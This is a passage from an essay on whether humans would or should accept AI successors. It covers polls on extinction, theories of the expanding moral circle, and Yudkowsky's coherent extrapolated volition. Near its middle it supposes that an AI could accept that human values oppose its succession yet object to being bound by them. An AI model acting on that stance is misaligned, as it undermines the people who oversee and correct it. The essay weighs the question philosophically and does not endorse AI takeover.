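| If humanity survives, it has a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that the deaths in the basic story distract people from the loss of the future. In a separate group devoted to reducing extinction risk, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded of the future.

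The sterilization story resembles the dwindling case from the previous section because humanity ends without violence, though nobody in the story chose to be sterile. The British answers suggest that the end of the species matters to many people even when nobody is killed, but the increase among Americans was small enough to be due to chance.

None of these stories includes a successor. In the last one, extinction prevents the wonderful future and also means that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Conscious AIs could have a wonderful future of their own and preserve that knowledge and culture. A good successor would make extinction seem much less bad to participants if they mainly minded losing happiness and culture, but would make little difference if they minded that no *humans* would be there. An experimenter could test which is true by adding a version in which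 humans die out and happy AIs remember them.

More recently, in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two small American samples (185 and 251 people) and a small Chinese one (143 people) whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Across the samples, 66 to 70 percent said it would be bad, 7 to 9 percent said it would be good, and 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither.

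Roughly a third of people didn't call extinction bad, but that doesn't make them successionists. Someone who calls extinction good may be thinking of the forests that would grow back. The majority's answers are just as hard to apply to succession, because most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. On average, participants called extinction bad even without suffering, though less so. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A peaceful successor that carried on our science might address the first and last concerns, but many people would say that the duty is to their own grandchildren.

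### Consent to succession

No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, although ordinary searches may have missed one. Pollsters have asked many related questions, mostly about fear and control.

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Fox News poll, 52 percent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47 percent were not very or not at all concerned.

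Whether people fear an outcome doesn't show whether they would accept it. A patient can dread an operation and still agree to it. Many of the 47 percent probably think that AI will never take control, and they might object strongly if it did.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with handing over the future now, because a successor we could switch off at any time wouldn't really be in charge. But it is compatible with handing over later. Christiano, for example, wants people to keep control until they have had a long time to think, and he doesn't rule out a successor after that.

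In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025), 41 percent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. About half of those supporters backed it strongly, while 49 percent of all respondents in that age group opposed it. The survey should be read with caution because the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group with an interest in an alarming headline, helped conduct it. The responses may also reflect opinions of lawmakers more than opinions of AI. An AI that sets tax rates for human citizens is closer to a civil servant than to a successor, and people who want better government presumably expect humans to live under it.

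### Saying and doing

All of these answers depend on how the pollster asks. YouGov revised its question about AI ending the human race because the earlier version assumed this could happen and came after a question about pausing AI. In the new version, YouGov listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, asked how likely each was, and asked about concern only if the respondent hadn't called the outcome impossible. A poll about succession would need even more care, because "replace" suggests violence and "successor" suggests a rightful heir.

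AIMS reports count people who only "somewhat agree" as agreeing and leave out those with no opinion, which also affects the results. In the representative sample from 2024, 40 percent weren't sure whether sentient AIs are possible, so many respondents were probably forming their opinions as they read the questions.

Different groups of volunteers also give different answers. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Of these, 57 percent supported banning sentient AI, nine points lower than in the representative sample. Prolific participants also showed less moral concern for AI. Age, politics, experience with AI and other measured traits explained only about 4 percent of this gap, so adjusting for those traits wouldn't close it. In the two extinction studies, Schubert and colleagues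 recruited their British participants through Prolific, and Coleman and colleagues recruited their American ones there.

People may also sincerely hold an attitude but give it little weight when it competes with other concerns. In one of Coleman's American samples, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When the other American sample ranked it against seven ordinary problems, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In that poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

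We should expect the same gap for concern about AI minds. It is easier to say that an imaginary AI deserves respect than to keep paying for the electricity of a sentient program that is no longer useful, and nobody in these surveys had to pay. The treatment of animals isn't encouraging, since many people say they care about animal suffering, yet 90 percent of the representative AIMS sample eat meat.

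Responses to written descriptions could also lead us to underestimate people's sympathy for AIs. People who feel nothing when they read about a sentient AI might feel a great deal for a robot that wept in front of them, as we would expect from the experiment on bodies and emotional expression. But they might feel just as much for a robot that only acted sad, and ignore a suffering program that had no face.

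Even careful answers are better evidence of what people think now than of what they would think after more thought. In the British study, reading one short paragraph about the long-term future more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Most people have thought far less about alien successors than about extinction, so their views on successors may be at least as easy to change.

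## Whether moral concern will widen to include non-human minds

Attitudes that shift easily might still shift in a predictable direction. People who expect AIs to eventually win moral concern often rely on the *expanding circle* thesis, the view that human societies tend over the long run to extend their concern to more kinds of beings. The thesis is a prediction, so whether it is true is a separate question from whether concern should widen. If people someday mourned deleted chatbots that had never felt anything, their concern would have widened by mistake, without benefiting anyone. Concern can also fail to widen when it should. Rome fell without abolishing slavery, though its slaves had as strong a claim to freedom as those later freed in Virginia.

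The image of the circle comes from the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869). He wrote that people's kind feelings at first include only the family, and that the circle then grows to include a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. He thought people in different ages were moving in the same direction, even though they didn't share the same standards or behave in the same way. Such a movement could stop at any point unless something keeps it going.

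### An escalator of reasons

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, took Lecky's passage as his epigraph and tried to say what keeps it going. He thinks altruism began with evolved tendencies to help relatives and to return favors. Once our ancestors could argue with one another, these tendencies began to change:

- A man takes nuts that another member of his tribe has gathered, but says that no one may take his. The others ask why the two cases are different.
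- "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy them, so he needs a reason that the whole group could accept. He might say that the best warriors deserve more nuts. This may be self-serving, but it commits him to taking fewer nuts when his own skills fade.
- People who argue like this come to see their own interests as no more important, from an ethical point of view, than anyone else's in the group.
- They can then ask why their group's interests should matter more than another group's. "Because it's my group" is too much like "because it's me", which they have already rejected.

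Singer compares reasoning to an escalator whose top we can't see when we step on. The people who first counted by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that this would lead to square roots and calculus. He doesn't claim that progress is steady. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The National Assembly ended this practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, but within a few years Napoleon's code limited the benefit to people from countries that treated the French equally well. France removed this restriction in 1819.

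Singer thinks reason should extend our moral concern beyond our own species, because species is as arbitrary a boundary as race. He would stop at sentience. If we try to imagine being a tree that someone is chopping down, we get "a perfect blank", so there is nothing to take into account. By this standard, a sentient AI deserves moral concern whatever it is made of. Singer also expects rational, social beings in "some remote galaxy" to tend toward impartiality, though he allows that the forces holding them back might be stronger than ours. He is more hopeful about aliens than Soares, who imagined an Ant Queen with no interest in anyone else's welfare. But Singer's argument covers only *social* beings, so it doesn't apply to the queen, who never had to justify herself to an equal.

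The escalator has at least two other possible exits. One is to say that everyone may favor their own kind. This is consistent, since it lets aliens favor aliens, and Singer accepts that people have special obligations to their families as long as everyone else has them too. Williams could defend his loyalty to humanity this way. Singer would answer that such a rule needs support. It might serve everyone's interests, in which case impartial concern is still the basis of ethics. It might be an independent moral truth, but he found such truths mysterious. Or it might be a mere preference, which we should weigh equally with all the others. Someone who thinks value depends on valuers can ask what reason we have to weigh preferences equally, other than that we prefer to. In his preface to the 2011 edition, Singer wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics. That could help him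 answer this objection, but only if he gave up the assumption that value depends on valuers.

Moral concern can also fail to widen because nobody asks whether it should. Singer draws on Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American racism, which found that white people's beliefs came under pressure because others kept disputing them and appealing to values that everyone claimed to hold. Chickens can't dispute people's beliefs, so only other humans can raise the matter, and a person who doesn't want to hear about it can usually change the subject.

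### Concern as a luxury

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), think that moral concern can widen a long way, but mainly when people are healthy, safe and fairly rich, and their institutions link them peacefully to other groups. They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good". They argue that people evolved a capacity for hostility to outsiders because, for much of prehistory, strangers might bring disease, start a fight or compete for scarce food. This capacity develops when people detect signs of such dangers, much as some water fleas grow armor only where there are predators.

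On this account, the circle can also shrink, and it tends to do so if harsh conditions return or if enough people wrongly believe they have. Leaders who want it to shrink can spread that belief through schools, newspapers and trusted experts. A teachers' manual in Nazi Germany told schools to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. This is awkward for Singer, because the pupils learned a rule that should have led them to consider everyone, along with an excuse for not applying it.

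Buchanan and Powell are writing about humans, but three details of their account bear on artificial minds. First, our ancestors took a much greater risk by trusting a dangerous stranger than by avoiding a harmless one. This may be why people who see one member of another group act violently readily conclude that the whole group is violent, but don't generalize in the same way from an act of kindness. If people treat AIs as a group, a murder by one AI could lead them to distrust all AIs, even if a million others are gentle.

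Second, propagandists who wanted people to kill Jews or Tutsis described them as rats or cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell call this a backhanded tribute to moral progress, since the propaganda would have been unnecessary if most people hadn't already believed that human beings deserve some consideration. An AI isn't human, so its enemies wouldn't need this kind of propaganda.

Third, a successor might closely resemble the dangers that make people hostile. It would be strange, powerful and perhaps numerous, and it might want the same resources we do. People could feel warmly toward the cloud people in their distant galaxy and still turn against conscious AIs that were taking their jobs. But if AIs made everyone rich and safe, they would create the conditions in which concern for outsiders grows most easily.

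Buchanan and Powell conclude that people who want concern to keep widening should reduce disease and poverty, build institutions through which different groups benefit from one another, and guard against anyone who gains from fear. They also warn that widening our concern too far could lead us to neglect our ties to particular people.

### Gains and losses

Moral concern has sometimes widened greatly. Britain passed a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, the United States abolished it in 1865, and Brazil followed in 1888. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country in which women could vote in national elections, and by the end of the twentieth century women could vote almost everywhere that men could. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 2022 it passed a law recognizing octopuses and crabs as sentient. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*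 (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) states that a report by the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues appears to have influenced this policy.

These gains fit Singer's account fairly well, since reformers did argue that the excluded were no different in the ways that mattered. But force and fear also played a part. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti won their freedom by revolt, it took a civil war to end slavery in the United States, and parliaments sometimes extended the vote because they feared unrest. If force and fear caused much of the change, we should be less confident that argument alone will extend moral concern to the next group.

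The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks moral concern may only seem to widen because people overlook the beings that have lost it. In *The Narrowing Circle*, he lists beings that once mattered a great deal and now hardly matter. The Greeks consulted oracles on affairs of state, and when a messenger told the Athenians he had met the god Pan, who felt neglected, they made amends. Families fed their dead and kept up their graves, but later generations dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them into paint. Medieval courts sometimes tried rats and insects, and even acquitted them. Branwen also points to American prisons, which hold at least fifty thousand men in solitary confinement on any given day. He argues that people who believe in the expanding circle assume what they are trying to show, because they count each addition as progress and define whatever they have dropped as something that never belonged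 there.

Gods are his most striking example but probably his weakest. He cites C. S. Lewis's remark that we don't call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he has only stopped believing there are mice in his house. Likewise, we shouldn't call people callous for neglecting Apollo if they think he doesn't exist. The dead are a somewhat better example, because you can believe that death is the end and still feel bound by a promise to a dying friend. Prisoners are better still, since everyone knows they exist and can suffer.

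However, Lewis's point also makes it harder to predict what will happen to AIs. People could keep their concern for every mind that feels and still decide that no AI feels anything. They would be changing a belief, or refusing to change one, and wouldn't notice that they had excluded anyone. They would also have a strong motive to believe that AIs feel nothing if their own comfort depended on the AIs' work.

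Some of Branwen's other examples suggest a cycle more than a trend in either direction. The moral status of abortion and infanticide has gone back and forth for thousands of years, and China has adopted and abandoned judicial torture several times.

Farmed animals are the hardest evidence for the thesis to explain. According to United Nations figures, people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. This is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has less than tripled. Someone could answer that farmed animals were never really inside the circle of moral concern, so it hasn't shrunk. People may even care about chickens more than their great-grandparents did, as the growth of animal welfare law suggests. But if so, concern can widen while harm increases enormously, because people enjoy cheap meat and don't see the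 chickens. A society might likewise pass laws to protect its household robots while running trillions of suffering minds in its data centers.

### How far different people's concern reaches

Averages hide large differences in moral concern between people who live at the same time. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that measures how far a person's concern extends. People place 30 entities, including family members, murderers, chickens and trees, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside altogether. Across six studies, the researchers found that people with wider circles volunteered more and were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental causes ahead of their own or their country's interests. They were also more willing to sacrifice their lives for others, from foreigners to animals and even plants. The scale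 helped to predict these things even after the researchers accounted for related traits, such as feeling connected to nature.

Volunteering is better evidence of moral concern than saying on a questionnaire that one would die for a tree, since respondents don't have to act on their answers. The results do suggest that wide concern is a real trait and not just a way of talking. In a later overview, *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues mention that theorists have long thought moral circles were expanding over history. A survey of living people can't confirm this, because it shows only that people who grew up with the same history can end up with very different circles.

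How widely people extend moral concern depends partly on their politics. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) found in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* that American liberals tended to direct more of their concern to the world as a whole and to non-human beings, while conservatives directed relatively more to family, nation and other humans. If AIs became a partisan issue, moral concern for them might rise and fall with elections.

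### What follows if AIs are included

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo argues that many non-humans belong inside the circle and that humans might not always take priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who review his book with two others, explain that he starts from uncertainty about whether future AIs, and perhaps some present ones, can feel or act as agents. Either ability might be enough to make them moral patients. Sebo proposes in a chapter title that if you might matter, we should assume you do. He also considers a more moderate rule, multiplying the harm to a being by the probability that it matters. If a program has a 10 percent chance of being able to suffer, we have reason under the first rule to treat it as if it can, and under the second to count its suffering a tenth as much.

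The reviewers think the first rule can't be literally right, because some chances are too small to act on. They make a related objection to Birch, who also favors caution, that it isn't obvious which mistake a cautious person should avoid. If we ban a kind of fishing because fish might feel pain, we definitely restrict the people who fish. The ban may still be right, but we can't justify it by caution alone.

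The number of non-human minds creates a bigger problem. There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each can feel even a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person, together they can feel over a thousand times as much as all eight billion of us. Future AIs might be even more numerous. If we add up everyone's interests and give equal interests equal weight, as Sebo thinks we may have to, humanity becomes a minor concern.

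Sebo accepts some of this. He says we might eventually have a duty to devote most of our resources to non-humans, and he imagines a world where humans "live primarily in service of others". For now, though, he thinks we can give ourselves some priority, because our species still has much to learn and we can't keep helping others unless we meet our own needs. He recommends policies that benefit both humans and non-humans, such as ending factory farming and developing AI slowly.

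Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this advice oddly mild. If humans are committing atrocities against billions of beings that matter, telling us to favor ourselves a little less is like telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves less often. They also question the defense that humans matter more because our minds are more sophisticated. If that reasoning ranks us above ants, it could also rank a more sophisticated AI above us. We might then have a duty to create such beings, "after which we can bow out". The reviewers don't endorse this conclusion, and say that readers may instead find it absurd and reject whichever principles led to it.

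This route from the expanding circle to successionism requires us to include AIs in our moral concern, add up interests across minds, and bring about as much good as possible. Someone who includes AIs by *respecting* them can reject the last two requirements. She can believe that it is wrong to torture a conscious program without believing that she must give up her house if two such programs would together benefit more from it.

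If many people come to think that concern for AIs leads to the end of humanity, they may refuse even to protect AIs from cruelty, which they would otherwise have been willing to do. Advocates for AI welfare might do well to keep their cause separate from the case for AIs succeeding humanity.

Moral concern could also extend to AIs in a way that Singer doesn't consider. The anthropologist Webb Keane, whom the reviewers discuss, suggests that people may treat AIs rather like gods, since AIs have no ordinary body, seem to know everything and give surprising answers that no one can fully explain. Worshippers might put an AI's interests ahead of human ones without asking whether it could feel.

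### Newcomers who could take over

AIs may differ from previously excluded groups in ways that make the lesson of those exclusions less useful. Yudkowsky observes that people who have learned that lesson often assume that anyone unwilling to let AIs build whatever civilization they want has not.

Groups that gained moral concern in the past had the same basic needs as the people who had excluded them. Readers of Frederick Douglass's account of his life as a slave could easily understand hunger, fear and the loss of a mother. Singer decides what is right by imagining living the lives of everyone affected. If we tried this with a very alien mind, we might be unable to imagine anything, as with a tree, because our imagination is limited, even if the mind was suffering terribly.

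Earlier newcomers could also speak for themselves, and what they said was good evidence of what they felt. Animals can't speak, which may be part of the reason they have done so much worse. AIs can speak very well, but a company could train one AI to say that it is in agony and another to say that it feels nothing, whatever the truth. We might be unable to rely on their testimony when deciding whether to include them.

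Humans could extend moral concern to every non-human mind without accepting any of them as a successor. Women gained the vote without displacing men. People protect dogs from cruelty without giving them political power, and could protect AIs in the same way. Past extensions of moral concern are therefore weak evidence about whether humans would agree to hand over the future.

Equal citizenship is a more complicated case, because it can transfer power when the new citizens are in the majority. In 1994 South Africa held its first election in which adults of every race could vote. The white minority lost control of the government, as it should have, and kept its right to vote. Someone might say that justice could require humans to accept the same result if AIs came to outnumber us.

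Black South Africans, however, were already living in their own country, and the government had wrongly excluded them. AIs would be in the majority only because someone had made so many of them. A company that could produce a million voters overnight could swing elections. A society that wanted to treat AIs as equals would therefore have good reason to decide how many to make, and who could make them, before giving any of them a vote.

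## What human values would endorse after reflection

Even a perfect survey of present attitudes might not show what people would endorse after reflection. Someone who wants to ban sentient AIs because she believes they would all be in pain might change her mind if she learned that they were enjoying themselves. We would then say that her first answer didn't express what she really cared about. To find out what people really care about, we would have to predict what they would think if they knew more and thought longer, and different methods of prediction could give different answers.

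### From a wish to a volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should predict what humans would endorse after reflection and act on that prediction, provided its makers could get it to pursue any goal they chose. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

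To extrapolate the volition of humanity, the AI would build a model of each person's mind and change the models, without changing anyone's actual mind. The steps are roughly these:

- The AI corrects each modeled person's false beliefs and adds knowledge they lack.
- It lets them think faster and for longer.
- It lets them become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If a Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
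- It lets them influence one another as they develop, because people don't grow up alone in padded cells.
- It looks for wishes that the modeled people share, and acts only on those.
- It does all this in the way people would want, which includes ignoring any desires they would not want it to count.

Whether a wish counts as shared depends on more than how many people hold it. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might block a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example in which people agree about some things but not others. Nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

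Yudkowsky originally wanted the AI to require more agreement before making something happen than before preventing it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, a prediction that we would someday admire some alien minds would be a much stronger reason to protect them than to give them the galaxy. But he already doubted this rule when he published it, because it might make the original procedure too hard to improve, and he meant that procedure only as a starting point that people's volitions could replace with something better.

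If the AI's models of people were detailed enough to be conscious, it would be creating billions of people just to find out what they thought. Yudkowsky hopes that rougher predictions would be good enough, but worries that they could be biased, especially about which simulations are conscious. Whether artificial successors would be conscious is one of the things we would most like to know about them.

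### If the answer horrifies us

Suppose the AI predicts that humanity, after reflection, would hand the future to a civilization of merged minds. Most people today might be appalled. Yudkowsky expects something in any good future to horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

However, he doesn't want us to trust the AI blindly. He considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or veto it, but not change it. If she saw a galaxy without humans, she would have to decide whether her horror was like that of someone from 1800 at an interracial wedding, or whether the prediction had gone wrong.

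It might help someone judging a proposed successor to know how far the AI had extrapolated human values. Yudkowsky distinguishes conclusions that people would accept as soon as someone explained them, conclusions they would accept only after long education and argument, and conclusions they would find incomprehensible. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but only if there were a comprehensible reason to do so. A judge who followed this rule might accept a very strange successor, but would reject one if the only argument for it was that wiser people would approve.

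### Whose volition counts

Yudkowsky thinks an AI should extrapolate the volitions of all living humans, not just those of its programmers, because programmers have no special right to decide humanity's future, and because people would have less reason to fight over an AI that served everyone. He asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and were afraid of getting it wrong. He would want them to include the whole world, and they would want the same from him, so he follows that advice himself. He also says he is trying not to be a jerk. Arbital explains that someone who has an AI give everyone a volcano lair isn't being selfish, but is still being a jerk to people who don't want one.

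Carlsmith is puzzled about why an AI should extrapolate everyone's values and not only its programmers'. If the programmers would still value fairness after reflection, an AI that extrapolated only them would discover this and treat everyone fairly. If they wouldn't, then including everyone would be a mistake by their own reflective standards. Part of his answer is that some choices can't be undone. If your mother is drowning and you ask a genie what to do instead of saving her, it might truthfully reply that you should have saved her, but that she has just drowned. Likewise, people who take over the world to find out whether they should have done so may learn too late that it was wrong. He adds that cooperation often succeeds only because people can trust each other not to grab power when they get the chance.

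He argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for including all humans also apply to some AIs. If, when the programmers have to choose, people already share the world with many AIs that are moral patients and at least as intelligent as humans, leaving those AIs out because they aren't human would be speciesism. If the programmers instead left them out because their values would make the future worse by human standards, they could exclude many humans for the same reason, and might end up including only themselves.

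Someone could defend the humans-only version as a peace treaty. The argument would be that only humans need a share, because humans might go to war over who controls a superintelligence and chickens won't. But by this reasoning, presidents and company directors would get a larger share than farmers, because they could do more damage. Any AIs strong enough to fight would also need a share, whether or not they could feel anything.

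Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) goes further than Carlsmith and proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings. Yudkowsky would let humans decide after reflection whether to include chimpanzees. Moret replies that nobody would accept this arrangement among humans. Under a similar arrangement, an AI would serve only the reflective wishes of men, on the grounds that reflective men would care about women. Perhaps they would, but women shouldn't have to rely on that. Moret thinks animals would face a greater risk, since humans already cause them immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. He also fears that a civilization that ignored non-human interests might create vast numbers of suffering digital minds, for example by simulating wild animals for research.

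One objection is that animals might want terrible things. Carlsmith mentions Yudkowsky's worry that a parasitic wasp with enhanced intelligence might still want to lay its eggs inside everyone. Moret answers that the victims' desire not to suffer would easily outweigh such wishes.

Extrapolating volition is harder to define for animals than for humans. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel would want after this process, but he thinks an AI could still model it. However, a squirrel has no opinion about what kind of squirrel it would like to become, so the AI would have to choose a direction for it, and the result may be no more the squirrel's wish than ours. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem about babies. Parents expect their babies to become adult humans, but the babies themselves don't, so an AI that extrapolated only what was already in a baby's mind might turn it into a kind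 of super-infant.

Moret doesn't claim we should definitely try his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then mistakenly fail to notice their suffering. People who opposed including animals might also react so strongly that the animals ended up worse off.

### How the choice of members can decide the answer

Suppose eight billion humans share the world with eighty billion conscious AIs, and everyone's preferences are equally strong. After reflection, six billion humans oppose handing the future to the AIs, while the other two billion and all the AIs support it. Most humans therefore oppose the handover, but if we count the AIs too, 82 billion support it and six billion oppose it. The procedure isn't a simple vote, but the choice of which minds to include nearly determines the outcome when the numbers differ this much.

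Moret worries that the superintelligence could change the result by creating new minds. If it had to satisfy whichever minds would exist after it acted, it could create masses of minds whose wishes were very easy to satisfy. He proposes that it instead serve the beings that exist at each moment and include new ones as they come into existence. The existing beings would know this rule, so they would be careful about which new minds to allow. This might restrain the superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop a company from making billions of AIs before anyone switched the superintelligence on.

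We can avoid some of this trouble by separating the question of what human standards endorse from the question of whose standards a superintelligence should act on. To answer the first, we should consult only humans, which isn't unfair to anyone. Humans might conclude after reflection that AIs deserve an equal say, or even that AIs should take over. But if a superintelligence is going to act on the answer, the others it affects can reasonably ask why only humans decided. So an AI could accept that human values oppose its succession and still object to being bound by them.

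### Whether reflection makes people more welcoming

Yudkowsky isn't sure that people always become kinder as they learn more, though successors would benefit if they did. He imagines that only 20 percent of people turn out to care about being nice. The other 80 percent might then let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds, since this wouldn't harm any of the voters. On Arbital's more hopeful view, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected might be enough to protect them. The same might be true of digital minds, unless many people wanted to use them as slaves.

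In his 2023 argument with Soares about human kindness, Christiano said that people care at least a little about what existing weak creatures want. Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that this would survive reflection. He thought people might come to care about all the minds that *could* exist, in which case those already alive would have no special claim. He expected that he would probably reach this view himself, and would prefer to give consideration to possible minds that seemed "cooler".

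Christiano asked whether this meant that people who thought for long enough would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better. If so, he said, it was a prediction about humans rather than AIs. He didn't believe that humanity as a whole would give up 99 percent of its kindness to existing creatures to optimize the world like utilitarians, and he expected ordinary people to doubt it too. Habryka held to his view, and thought that "weak", "existing" and even "agent" might be confused ideas that we would abandon once we understood the world better.

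Someone else objected that people would stop reflecting if they saw it leading somewhere horrible. Habryka replied that the outcome needn't seem horrible to the people doing the reflecting. He knew people who had reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Their reasoning horrified him, but they were quite comfortable with it.

Neither side offered much evidence, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter. Some people become utilitarians after thinking hard about ethics, but others who think just as hard become more convinced that they shouldn't treat individuals as replaceable. Williams and Singer both spent their careers on these problems and still disagreed about whether to side with humanity against benevolent aliens.

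The dispute also has implications for human replacement that neither man discussed. If Habryka is right, reflection might make people more welcoming to the best possible successors but less tolerant of the ones that actually exist. They might also stop minding their own replacement, because humans are existing creatures too, and their atoms could be used for something better. If Christiano is right, reflective people would be more likely to leave an odd, second-rate alien civilization alone, and to want to be left alone themselves.

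### Two sisters and one successor

Even if we include only humans, we have to decide how to idealize them. Arbital concedes that terms such as "know more" seem to depend on values. Reading every fact about a torture chamber and spending a night in one are both ways of knowing more, but they might change a person in very different ways. Yudkowsky grants that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. He is willing to accept this as long as the future is a nice place to live.

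In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith questions the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may give conflicting results. If we use the person's present values to choose among them, we rely on the values we were trying to improve. If we ask an idealized version to choose, we have to decide which version to ask. He concludes that we can decide how much authority to give different imagined versions of ourselves, but that we don't automatically have to obey any of them.

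To see how this could affect a judgment about successors, imagine two sisters, Hana and Ruth, who both hate cruelty and prejudice, love their family, and feel uneasy about AI. A civilization of conscious AIs asks humanity to let it inherit the future. The AIs are happy, curious and kind, but they don't love anyone in particular. When one dies, the others make another just as good and don't mourn. The sisters learn the same facts about the AIs and have as long as they like to think.

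Hana starts by thinking about prejudice. She remembers their grandfather refusing to attend a cousin's wedding because of the groom's religion, and calling this loyalty. She decides she wants to become someone who never cares more about a person just because that person is hers. When she then considers the AIs, they seem to have achieved this, and her unease about them reminds her of her grandfather. She is happy for them to inherit the future.

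Ruth starts by thinking about their mother's death. A friend once told her that the world is full of equally kind people, which was true but didn't comfort her. She decides that loving particular people is one of the best things about her, and that she wants to become better at it. When she considers the AIs, they seem to lack what she values most. She is glad they are happy but doesn't want them to replace people. Later she remembers the wedding too, and concludes that her grandfather's fault was his cruelty to the groom.

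Neither sister has made an obvious mistake, and each has become more like the person she wished to be. Each might have reached the opposite conclusion if Hana had started with their mother and Ruth with the wedding. If they talk afterward, each will judge the other's argument by the ideal she has already adopted. They might agree if they talk from the beginning, but perhaps only on the more persuasive sister's view.

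An AI that extrapolated both sisters' values in every possible order might report that they don't agree and leave the matter open. But leaving it open wouldn't be neutral, because humans would keep the future in the meantime, as Ruth wants. The example is invented, so it can't show how often people would divide like this, but it does show that more knowledge and time might not lead them to agree.

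### Agreeing or trading

If there were moral facts independent of what anyone valued, careful thinkers might eventually discover them and agree. Assuming that value depends on valuers, we have less reason to expect agreement, though people might still agree because human minds are so alike. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't count on most people converging on the right moral views and acting on them. They are more hopeful that people who still disagree could compromise through trade.

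Hana and Ruth might both accept a division like the one Bentham's Bulldog suggests, with humans keeping the solar system and AIs settling the distant galaxies. Trade would be much harder if Ruth couldn't bear anyone living without love anywhere, because every galaxy Hana gained would be a loss to Ruth.

Even people who agree to bargain need to know what happens if the talks fail. One proposal is to hold a lottery that makes one person dictator. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a problem with this. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as the heaven that the other 99 percent would create is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery's expected value for the majority is 0.99 minus 1, or −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, so the majority would do better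 to give the sadists every galaxy in return for a promise not to create the hell.

Yudkowsky agrees that this is enough reason not to start from such a lottery. We could instead start from a rule that nobody may torture anyone, whether or not the talks succeed. The sadists would complain that this rigged the negotiations against them, but most people, on reflection, would probably be glad we had started from that rule.
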